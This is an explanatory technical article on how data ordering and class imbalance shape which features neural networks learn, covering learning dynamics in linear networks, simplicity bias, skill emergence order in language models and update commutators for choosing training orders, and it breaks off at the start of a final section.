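# How data ordering and class imbalance change which features a neural network learns over training

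## What a feature is and how training data reach a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, updates the weights after every few examples, so the result can depend on the order in which the examples arrive, called data ordering, as well as on their content. Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of examples per category. Data ordering and class imbalance both influence which properties of the input a network learns, when it learns them, how strongly they shape its internal activity and whether they survive later training.

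Class imbalance and data ordering are both ordinary features of training data. Medical records contain few examples of rare diseases, and a language model receives its training text in some order, whether or not anybody chose it.

### A training step

Take a network that receives a photograph and outputs the kind of bird in it. Each training photograph comes with the right answer, its label. The loss is a number that measures how far the output lies from the label. If $\ell_j(w)$ is the loss on example $j$ when the weights are $w$, the average over $m$ examples is

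$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j(w),$$

and training aims to make this average small. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ contains one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k G_k,$$

where $G_k$ is the gradient at the current weights, or an estimate of it, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 2.0 with a gradient entry of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 1.95.

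Computing the exact gradient requires a calculation for every example in the dataset. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that this may be infeasible when there are millions of examples. Practitioners therefore estimate the gradient by averaging the gradients for a small random subset of examples, called a minibatch. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible minibatches equals the full gradient. Any single estimate has some error, which tends to be smaller for larger minibatches.

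An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an illustration from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in minibatches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. In a common scheme called random reshuffling, the training program randomly splits the dataset into minibatches at the start of each epoch and uses each minibatch once. Every example thus appears exactly once per epoch, in a new random order each time. Independent random draws would repeat some examples and miss others.

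The basic update depends only on the current weights and the current minibatch, so earlier examples affect it only through their effect on the weights. Many training programs add momentum, a running average of past gradients that gives exponentially less weight to older ones, so recent minibatches also directly affect the next step. Most programs lower the learning rate during training, because at a constant rate the errors in the minibatch gradients keep the weights moving around near a minimum, while shrinking steps let them settle. The same gradient therefore moves the weights less if it comes late in training.

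### Features and representations

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as an abstract property of an input that matters for the task, such as the shape of an object in a picture or the topic of a sentence. Formally, a feature is the value $f(I)$ of some function $f$ applied to the input $I$. It can depend on several parts of the input together, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Research on what networks learn uses "feature" in this sense, whereas in everyday machine learning the word means an input variable, such as the temperature column in a table of weather readings.

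A representation is the pattern of activity that an input $I$ produces inside the network, usually in one layer. It is a list of numbers $\phi(I)$, one for each unit in the layer. Researchers ask two questions about a feature and a representation, and the answers can differ.

One is whether the feature's value is readable from the activity. The standard tool is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced under that name. The researcher leaves the network's weights alone, records $\phi(I)$ for many inputs, and trains a separate linear classifier on the recordings. The classifier computes a score for each possible value of the feature,

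$$z = W\phi(I) + b,$$

and picks the value with the highest score. Its accuracy on fresh inputs measures how readable the feature is. The restriction to a linear classifier matters, because a more powerful one might work out the feature for itself from raw ingredients in the activity.

Probe accuracy depends on the dataset as well as the representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear readability has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, if nine in ten inputs share the same value of the feature, a probe that ignores the representation and always answers with that value scores 90%. High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a representation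 can hold information that no later computation uses. Testing whether the network uses it requires intervening on the activity itself.

The other question is how much of the activity a feature accounts for. Variance explained answers it with a regression in the reverse direction, from the feature to the representation. First subtract the average representation, so that $\phi(I)$ measures departures from the mean. Then find the matrix $W_f$ that best predicts $\phi(I)$ from $f(I)$, and compare the remaining error with the total variation:

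$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(I) - \phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}.$$

Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and compute $R_f^2$ on another. When they follow a feature through training, they divide by the total variance at the end of the run, which puts all the time points on one scale.

Suppose a layer has two units and the inputs are red or blue circles and squares, with all four combinations equally common. Shape is coded as $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, and colour as $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The first unit's activity is three times the shape value, and the second's equals the colour value. A red circle then produces $(3, 1)$ and a blue square $(-3, -1)$. Every representation has squared length $9 + 1 = 10$. Predicting the activity from shape alone leaves a squared error of 1, so shape explains 90% of the variance.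 Colour alone leaves a squared error of 9 and explains 10%. A linear probe can still read both features without error from the sign of the relevant unit, so a feature can be fully learned even if it accounts for a small part of the activity.

The percentages add up to 100 only because shape and colour are independent in this set. Without the blue circles and red squares, each feature would predict the other, so each would explain 100% of the variance and the same variation would be counted twice. Correlated features are common in imbalanced data, and it is hard to divide the explained variance between them.

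### Which examples, how often, and in what order

A training set of eight pictures, six circles (c1 to c6) and two squares (s1 and s2), illustrates three things that can vary separately. The network receives one picture per step.

| What changes | Sequence of pictures | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | c1 s1 c2 c3 c4 s2 c5 c6 | |
| Which examples | c1 s1 c2 c3 c4 s2 c5 **c7** | Six circles and two squares, in the same positions |
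| How often each kind appears | c1 s1 c2 s2 c3 s1 c4 s2 c5 s1 c6 s2 | The eight distinct pictures |
| Order | c1 c2 c3 c4 c5 c6 s1 s2 | Every picture and the number of times it appears |

Composition here means which examples a run contains and how many times each appears. Order is the sequence of those examples once the composition is fixed. Separating the two takes care in practice. Showing the squares more often lengthened the run from eight steps to twelve, and keeping it at eight would have meant showing fewer circles.

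The effects of order and class balance are even harder to separate when the data are sorted by a score. A curriculum is an order of training examples by difficulty, quality or some other measure. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat the distribution of the data and its order as separate influences on learning, but also describe a curriculum as a reweighting of the distribution over time. Both descriptions are right, because scores are seldom independent of class. If the squares are the hardest pictures, an easy-to-hard order in minibatches of four puts four circles in the first minibatch and two circles with two squares in the second. Squares make up a quarter of the dataset, but none of the first minibatch and half of the second. A change in what the network learns might then come from the gradual rise in difficulty or from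 the absence of squares early on.

One way to tell these apart is to sort by difficulty within each shape and keep three circles and one square in every minibatch. Many curricula also change the mix of examples over the whole run. If training makes two passes over the four easiest pictures before one pass over all eight, the easy pictures appear three times each and the others once. Both squares are among the others, so their share of the run falls from a quarter to an eighth.

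### Rare classes and rare subgroups

The usual measure of class imbalance is the imbalance ratio, the number of majority examples divided by the number of minority examples. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, extends it to any number of classes by dividing the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest. The ratio has a minimum of 1, when all classes are the same size, and no maximum. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, people with blond hair make up 15% of the training examples, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). The imbalance ratio for classifying hair as blond or not blond is therefore 85/15, or about 5.7.

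With three or more classes, the ratio ignores the sizes of all but the largest and smallest. It also leaves out how hard the classes are to separate. *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) points out that overlap between the classes often makes the damage from imbalance worse. Rarity also affects how often the network sees a class during an epoch. Ten rare examples in a dataset of 1,000 can appear in at most ten of the epoch's twenty minibatches, so at least half of the steps contain nothing from the rare class.

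A dataset with equal classes can still have imbalanced subgroups. A subgroup is a subset of the data defined by more than its label, often by the label and another attribute. For example, a dataset might have 100 photographs of waterbirds and 100 of landbirds, with 95 of the waterbirds over water and 95 of the landbirds over land. The class imbalance ratio is 1, but there are 19 times as many waterbirds over water as over land. The bird's body is the core feature, which determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which matches the label in most training examples but doesn't determine it. A network that used only the background would classify 190 of the 200 photographs correctly but get every waterbird over land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, would therefore be zero.

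Three numbers describe all the proportions in this example. Let $p$ be the share of waterbirds in the dataset, $\alpha_w$ the share of waterbirds photographed over water, and $\alpha_l$ the share of landbirds photographed over land. The four subgroups then have proportions

$$p\alpha_w,\quad p(1-\alpha_w),\quad (1-p)\alpha_l,\quad (1-p)(1-\alpha_l).$$

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) generalizes this description, with one number for the balance of the labels and two for each further attribute. Class imbalance means that $p$ is far from one half. The bird example has $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha_w = \alpha_l = 0.95$. Setting $\alpha_w$ to 0.95 and $\alpha_l$ to 0.05 would put 95% of both kinds of bird over water. Land backgrounds would then be rare, but the background would not help predict the label. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call this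 attribute imbalance and distinguish it from spurious correlation, where the attribute predicts the label in the training data.

### When order should not matter

It is not obvious that order ought to have any effect. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. When data arrive, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales so that the total is 1. For a hypothesis $h$ and batches of data $D_1, \ldots, D_T$ that are independent once $h$ is given,

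$$p(h \mid D_1, \ldots, D_T) \propto p(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(D_t \mid h).$$

In *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024) prove order invariance using only the fact that a product does not depend on the order of its factors.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. After two heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 72%. If the first flip is a tail instead, the probability after that flip is 29%. After two heads and a tail in any order, it is 50.6%, so the order of the flips affects only the intermediate probabilities.

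The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning data whose joint probability is the same in every order. Repeated tosses of one coin are exchangeable, but ten years of share prices are not, so an ideal learner would pay attention to their sequence. The argument also depends on the updating rule. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) contrasts ordinary Bayesian updating with Jeffrey's rule, a method for uncertain evidence whose results generally depend on order.

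Gradient descent adds where the Bayesian learner multiplies, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result either. If each example's gradient were fixed, the total change in the weights would be the same for any sequence, given a constant learning rate. But an example's gradient depends on the current weights, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes order dependence to the fact that training on one batch changes the weights at which the next gradient is evaluated. The effect is small for a single pair of steps. According to *the training example lie bracket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, swapping two updates changes the result only at second order in the learning rate. Benjamin and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights stay fixed during training, which happens in certain infinitely wide networks. These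 gradients drift in networks of ordinary width.

A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, has a single minimum, and the weights can settle there whatever the order of the examples if the learning rate shrinks during training. *The Order Is The Message* states more broadly that order is irrelevant to the final solution whenever the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, but a convex loss can have a flat bottom with many equally good solutions. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so two orders of the same examples can lead to different solutions. Networks with different weights may still have learned the same features. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. A comparison of what two networks have learned therefore has to look at their outputs and representations as well as their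 weights.

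## What a network learns first when the data are shuffled

Random reshuffling gives every example a new random place in each epoch, so no example systematically appears earlier than the others. Networks still learn some examples long before others, and these are largely the same examples across different initial weights and shuffles. A network's implicit curriculum is the order in which it learns examples or skills from shuffled data. A curriculum that a trainer imposes acts in addition to this implicit one.

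### A shared order of learning

To measure the agreement, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same architecture, each with its own random initial weights and minibatches. For an example $x$ with label $y$, they computed the share of the $N$ networks that classify it correctly after $e$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{TPa}^e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i^e(x) = y\right].$$

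When 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, nearly all the copies got an image wrong or nearly all got it right at any given epoch. By contrast, if each copy had been right 60% of the time and made its mistakes independently, about 16 would have been right on a typical image. As training went on, more and more images moved from wrong to right. Averaging the fraction of copies that classify an image correctly over all epochs gives the image's accessibility score, which is higher for images that networks learn earlier.

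Accessibility scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with AlexNet's, even though AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 learned the images that AlexNet could learn before learning others. The learning order was also consistent for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, faces and questions from a programming forum. It stayed consistent when the learning rate, batch size or activation function changed, and networks trained on different random parts of a dataset learned a common test set in almost the same order. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also found a consistent learning order in language models trained on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer, across 40 combinations of model size and training subset.

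The order in which neural networks tend to learn examples depends on both the learner and the data. Hacohen and colleagues compared the networks with AdaBoost, a method that builds a classifier by adding simple ones step by step. On small photographs, AdaBoost's learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the networks. The order shared by the networks largely disappeared on artificial images of striped patches in twelve overlapping classes, and on points from two heavily overlapping clouds. It also disappeared when the researchers gave photographs random labels, which the networks could memorize but not generalize from. Hacohen and colleagues did not explain what makes a particular example easy. Imposing the order as a curriculum did not seem to improve learning.

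### The average answer comes first

Before a network tells inputs apart, it often learns how common the labels are. The optimal constant solution is the best output that ignores the input altogether:

$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{ocs}} = \arg\min_{\hat{y}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat{y}, y_i).$$

The constant output that minimizes squared error is the average label. In the hair-colour task with 15% blond examples, this output assigns 0.15 to "blond" and 0.85 to "not blond" for every photograph. Choosing the more likely label then gives 85% accuracy without using any feature of the image.

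In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) followed linear and convolutional networks as they learned a task with hierarchical labels. Early in training, the outputs for all inputs moved together and came close to the average label, and they separated only afterwards. People who learned a version of the task over three days showed a similar early response bias.

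Part of the cause is the bias term, which acts like the weight on an input that always equals 1. Every example contributes to the gradient of the bias, but only examples that contain a feature contribute to the gradient of that feature's weight. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under symmetry conditions on the data, linear networks with bias terms learn the constant solution first, even if the bias starts at zero.

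Linear networks without bias terms skipped this phase when their inputs were uncorrelated. Convolutional networks without bias terms still went through it on ordinary handwritten digits, because what the images have in common acts like a constant input. When Rubruck and colleagues removed the correlations between classes by putting each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, the early phase disappeared.

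*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that language models' early predictions approached the frequency of each word in the training text before they reflected which word tends to follow which. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) proposes using these frequencies to set the final layer's bias before training, so that the model doesn't have to learn them.

### How frequency sets the learning time

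A constant input is present in every example. For features present in only some examples, we can derive an exact relation between frequency and learning time in a small network, following Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013). *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* studies linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Adding a second such layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns.

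Suppose a feature has its own input, which equals 1 in a fraction $p$ of the examples and 0 in the rest. The correct output is $y$ when the feature is present. The input directions of different features are orthogonal, and each feature has its own path through the network, so learning one leaves the others alone. A weight $u$ leads from the input to the hidden layer and a weight $v$ from there to the output. The network's response to the feature is their product, the strength $a = uv$. With squared error, the feature contributes

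$$L = \frac{p}{2}(y - uv)^2$$

to the average loss. For small gradient steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights change as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = p\,v\,(y-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = p\,u\,(y-uv).$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = v\frac{du}{dt} + u\frac{dv}{dt} = p\,(u^2+v^2)(y-a).$$

These equations keep $u^2 - v^2$ constant. If the two weights start out small and equal, they stay equal, so $u^2 = v^2 = a$ and

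$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2p\,a\,(y-a).$$

The factor $a$ makes the start slow, because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weight in the other. Growth speeds up as both weights increase, then slows again as $a$ nears its target. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{y}{1+\left(\dfrac{y}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2pyt}},$$

and the strength reaches half its target at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2py}\ln\left(\frac{y}{a_0}-1\right).$$

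With $y = 1$ and an initial strength $a_0 = 0.001$, we can compare a feature present in 90% of examples with one present in 10%.

| Frequency $p$ | Time to 10% of target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 45.5 |

The feature that is nine times rarer takes nine times as long to learn. When the common feature reaches half strength, the rare one has grown only from 0.001 to about 0.002. If training stopped at time 10, the network would have learned the common feature almost completely and less than 1% of the rare one.

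Both features reach half strength at the same exposure, 3.45, where exposure is the feature's frequency multiplied by time. In this model, the network learns as much from each encounter with a rare feature as from each encounter with a common one, but the rare encounters are further apart. Real classifiers can learn rare classes even more slowly than this, because classes share weights and the gradient from a common class can work against a rare one.

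In the formula, a larger target $y$ also shortens the learning time, so the network can learn a rare feature with a strong effect on the output before a more common one with a weak effect. Smaller initial weights lengthen the learning time only logarithmically, so starting from 0.000001 instead of 0.001 doubles the time to half strength.

In a single-layer network, the rare feature also takes nine times as long as the common one to reach half strength, with times of about 6.9 and 0.8. But both features grow from the first step, without the long wait and sudden rise that a second layer adds. When the common feature reaches half strength, the rare one is already at 7%.

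Although the assumptions are restrictive, the curves also describe some networks that don't meet them. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks with small random initial weights followed the curves fairly closely. So did networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, although the researchers warned that this result probably depends on the task. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of frequency directly by training a network on five skills. Each skill required telling whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits was odd or even, and part of the input indicated which skill applied. The first skill appeared about 13 times as often as the fifth. A two-layer nonlinear network learned much more slowly than the formula implies because it had to discover which positions mattered,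 so they fitted one constant, a 22-fold slowdown, on a network that learned a single skill. With that constant, the formula predicted when the network would learn each of the five skills. The timing also fitted a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

Features that apply to many kinds of thing have a similar advantage. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analyzed a dataset with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants helps predict the properties of all four, while the distinction between birds and fish helps with only two. The broad distinction accounts for more of the training data, so the network learns it first. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual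 species.

### Simple patterns before complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before complex ones. "Simple" needs a definition in each case. In the linear network, a simple solution uses only a few of the strongest directions in the data.

The statistics of a class of images can be ordered by complexity, starting with the average value of each pixel, followed by covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together, and then relations among three or more pixels. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks learn them in this order. They edited images of one class so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of another class. A dog edited to match the goldfish class turns reddish but still looks like a dog. Between about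 16 and 4,000 training steps, image classifiers tended to put the edited images in the class whose pixel statistics they matched, and the effect peaked at around 500 steps. The researchers also generated images that had the means and covariances of a real class but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks became good at classifying these early in training and later lost the ability, as one would expect if they had come to rely on more complex statistics.

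Belrose and colleagues proved that in text, the frequencies of short word sequences, or n-grams, are the counterpart of means, covariances and higher statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 saved models with n-gram probabilities. The predictions first correlated best with single-word frequencies, then with two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Across a transformer and two other architectures, the probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

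A network may also learn only the simple pattern. In experiments where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling the complex features did not change the networks' classifications. Once the simple feature has brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remains for learning the others.

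The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also change the order in which a network learns features. Muon, a recent optimizer that developers have used for large language models, rescales each update so that weak directions in a weight matrix move as fast as strong ones. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon learns all its components at the same speed, and so finishes the weaker ones first. They also trained nonlinear networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position identified the digit. Networks trained with plain gradient descent relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than those trained with Muon. With a brighter pixel this result reversed, because the pixel had become the stronger feature and the networks trained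 with gradient descent learned it first. The learning times in the table above therefore apply to plain gradient descent, and the order of features may differ under Muon even with identical data.

### The order of skills in language models

A language model's average loss falls smoothly during training, but its loss on an individual token (a word or piece of a word in a particular context) often falls in one short interval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the losses on individual tokens in models of up to 6 billion parameters. S-shaped curves fitted these losses well, and the drop for a given token came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. The resemblance to the linear network is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues use the curve as a convenient summary and don't claim that token losses follow its equation exactly.

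In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also learn whole skills in a shared order. They wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks included copying a string, putting a word in capitals, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. Most of the composite tasks chained simple operations. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, requires forming "running" and then putting it in capitals. The researchers tested versions of ten open models saved during training, from four families and with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task.

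The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Changes of case came next, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multistep and harder composite tasks came towards the end. Two models from the same developers, one trained mostly on natural language and the other with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87, so the order stayed similar despite a considerable change in the data.

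Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their component tasks, as happened in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both. All 3 involved picking out the first letter of a word. A composite task might emerge late because it depends on its components or because text that requires it is rare, and the order of emergence alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

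The agreement also depends on what counts as learning a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached half or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading, since a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold may inflate the correlation, because the researchers ranked all the skills a model never acquired as tied for last. If two models fail at the same hard tasks, those ties raise their correlation.

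The order of learning is reflected in the models' internal activity. For each task, the researchers averaged the activity just before a correct answer to get a list of numbers called a function vector. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task had developed during training, using only the learning curves of other tasks and the similarity of their function vectors. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they explained 99% for translating from French to English and capitalizing the result, but only 51% for the same task from English to French. Errors grew in every model when the researchers used only simple tasks for the prediction, so composite tasks must share something in their development that their separate parts don't capture. Because the vectors come from correct answers, the method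 needs a model that can already do the task at least some of the time, so it can reconstruct how a skill developed but can't forecast one the model has yet to acquire.

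## Why swapping two training steps changes the weights

The smallest change to the order of training data is a swap of two neighbouring steps. A short calculation gives the resulting change in the weights, and it can be extended to estimate which of two orders will give the lower loss on a third dataset.

### Deriving the update commutator

Let A and B be two pieces of training data, each a single example, a minibatch or a whole dataset. Training starts from weights $w_0$ with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the average losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ at $w_0$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the Hessians at the same point. A Hessian is a square table of second derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient entry for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases. The product $H_B g_A$ is therefore the rate at which B's gradient changes as the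 weights move in the direction of $g_A$.

A step on A leads to $w_A = w_0 - \eta g_A$. The next step uses B's gradient at $w_A$, which differs slightly from its gradient at $w_0$:

$$g_B(w_A) = g_B - \eta H_B g_A + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$ when the learning rate falls. Taking the step on B gives

$$w_{AB} = w_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3).$$

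For the opposite order, exchange the letters:

$$w_{BA} = w_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B + O(\eta^3).$$

The terms in $\eta$ are the same sum and cancel, which leaves

$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

The expression in parentheses is the update commutator, which mathematicians call the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. Dherin (2023) brought it into the study of deep-learning optimization in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*. Halving the learning rate halves each step but cuts the difference between the weights produced by the two orders to about a quarter.

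In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) checked the formula on small image classifiers by taking the same two training steps in both orders. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the measured difference in the weights was 88% of the predicted size at a learning rate of 0.1 and 99.9% at 0.003.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, with loss $L_A = \tfrac12 w^2$ on example A and $L_B = \tfrac12 (w-1)^2$ on example B. Training on A moves the weight towards 0, and training on B moves it towards 1. The gradients are $w$ and $w - 1$, and both Hessians equal 1. Training starts at $w = 0.5$, halfway between the minima, with a learning rate of 0.1.

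| Order | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| B then A | 0.55 | 0.495 |

The difference is 0.01. The formula gives $0.1^2 \times (1 \times 0.5 - 1 \times (-0.5)) = 0.01$, which is exact because both losses have constant curvature. A single step on the sum of the two losses would have left the weight at 0.5.

The example seen last affects the result slightly more. Each step moves a tenth of the way to its own example's minimum, so the later step also shrinks the earlier step's contribution by a tenth. After two steps, the earlier example's minimum has a coefficient of 0.09 in the result, and the later one's has a coefficient of 0.10.

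With many weights, the two losses can also differ in curvature. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) works out the case of two bowl-shaped quadratic losses. In this case, different minima are enough to make the order of the steps matter. If the long and short axes of the two bowls point in different directions, swapping the steps produces a further difference in the weights, which depends on the starting point.

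The commutator is zero if A and B are identical, or if they affect separate weights. Dherin argues that it should usually be small for two batches from the same task, because their gradients tend to agree, and large when the data change sharply. Agreement between the gradients isn't quite enough to make the commutator small, though, because the two Hessians must also act on them in nearly the same way. Gradients at right angles don't guarantee a zero commutator either, because multiplying $g_A$ by $H_B$ can change its direction.

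### Predicting the better order

A difference in the weights may or may not matter for a particular purpose. Let E be a target dataset, such as held-out text of the kind the model will have to handle, and let $g_E$ be the gradient of its loss. The change in the target loss is approximately the weight difference projected onto this gradient:

$$L_E(w_{AB}) - L_E(w_{BA}) = \eta^2\, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

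The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the score is negative, A then B gives the lower target loss. In the one-weight example, a target loss of $\tfrac12(w - 0.8)^2$ has gradient $-0.3$ at $w = 0.5$, so the score is $0.01 \times (-0.3) = -0.003$. The actual losses are 0.0435 for A then B and 0.0465 for B then A.

Rukhovich and colleagues used this projection to examine training schedules that mix two domains, or kinds of data. Wherever the score is nonzero, some small rearrangement of a mixed schedule lowers the target loss without changing the total amount of either domain, so a locally optimal schedule would use only one domain at a time there. The result describes very small changes, so it doesn't show that long unmixed blocks are best.

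Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the projection to choose an order before training. He evaluates the target gradient at $w_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B)$, the point that both orders reach in a first-order approximation. The method computes the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a gradient. This avoids building the full Hessian, which would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, scoring a pair of domains took 0.8 seconds, while trying both orders with 20 steps on each domain took 10.8 seconds.

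One set of tests used instruction tuning, which trains a language model to carry out written requests. Sweeney used task categories as the domains and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the language-model experiments, he generally trained only two weight matrices in the final layer, or 1–2% of the weights, and used the same minibatches for both orders. With one step on each domain, the score identified the order with the lower target loss in 471 of 480 trials, or 98.1%. With twenty steps on each, the score computed from the starting weights was right in 73.1% of trials. When the training data were pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%.

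Sweeney also tested a method that chooses the order using only gradients. It ends training with the domain whose gradient has the higher cosine similarity to the target's. On text from 17 domains, including legal documents, computer code and encyclopedia articles, this method chose the right order in 77.5% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B, while the commutator score did so in 93.6%. Across four language models, the commutator score's average accuracy was between 82% and 92%. In an image-generating model, its lead over the cosine method was small, at 91.1% to 88.9%.

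These percentages count correct choices regardless of how much the two orders differed in loss, and the differences were small. At a learning rate of 0.001, the target losses from the two orders differed by an average of 0.0003 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.0008 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B grew about eightfold when the learning rate tripled, close to the ninefold increase that the formula implies.

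### Ranking many domains

With 85 domains there are far too many possible sequences to try. Sweeney scores each pair of domains as a match in a tournament and places domains with a high total score early. For domains $i$ and $j$, the score in favour of putting $i$ first is

$$S_{ij} = g_E \cdot (H_i g_j - H_j g_i) = g_j \cdot (H_i g_E) - g_i \cdot (H_j g_E).$$

The second form holds because Hessians are symmetric. It needs only one Hessian product per domain, $H_i g_E$, so 85 products in total instead of two for each of the 3,570 pairs.

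Sweeney ranked 85 programming languages for a model whose target was Python code, then trained for one step on each in that order. That order reached the 99th percentile of 500 random orders. An order for 56 academic subjects reached between the 99.0th and 99.6th percentiles. Results were weaker but still good with fewer domains and five steps on each. For example, an order for ten programming languages reached the 86th percentile.

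For comparison, Sweeney ordered the domains from the largest gradient to the smallest, which ranked below the first percentile for the 56 subjects. Reversing a sequence flips the sign of every pairwise term, so to leading order it turns one of the worst sequences into one of the best. Sorting from the smallest gradient to the largest should therefore have done about as well as the tournament on those subjects, with much less compute. Sweeney reports results only for the descending order, and he doesn't claim that every use of gradient size would fail.

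### Where the difference appears in a model's output

The commutator is a list of weight changes, and it is hard to tell from these alone what the model has learned differently. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, translated it into effects on individual tokens by assigning each token in the vocabulary a share of the predicted difference in target loss.

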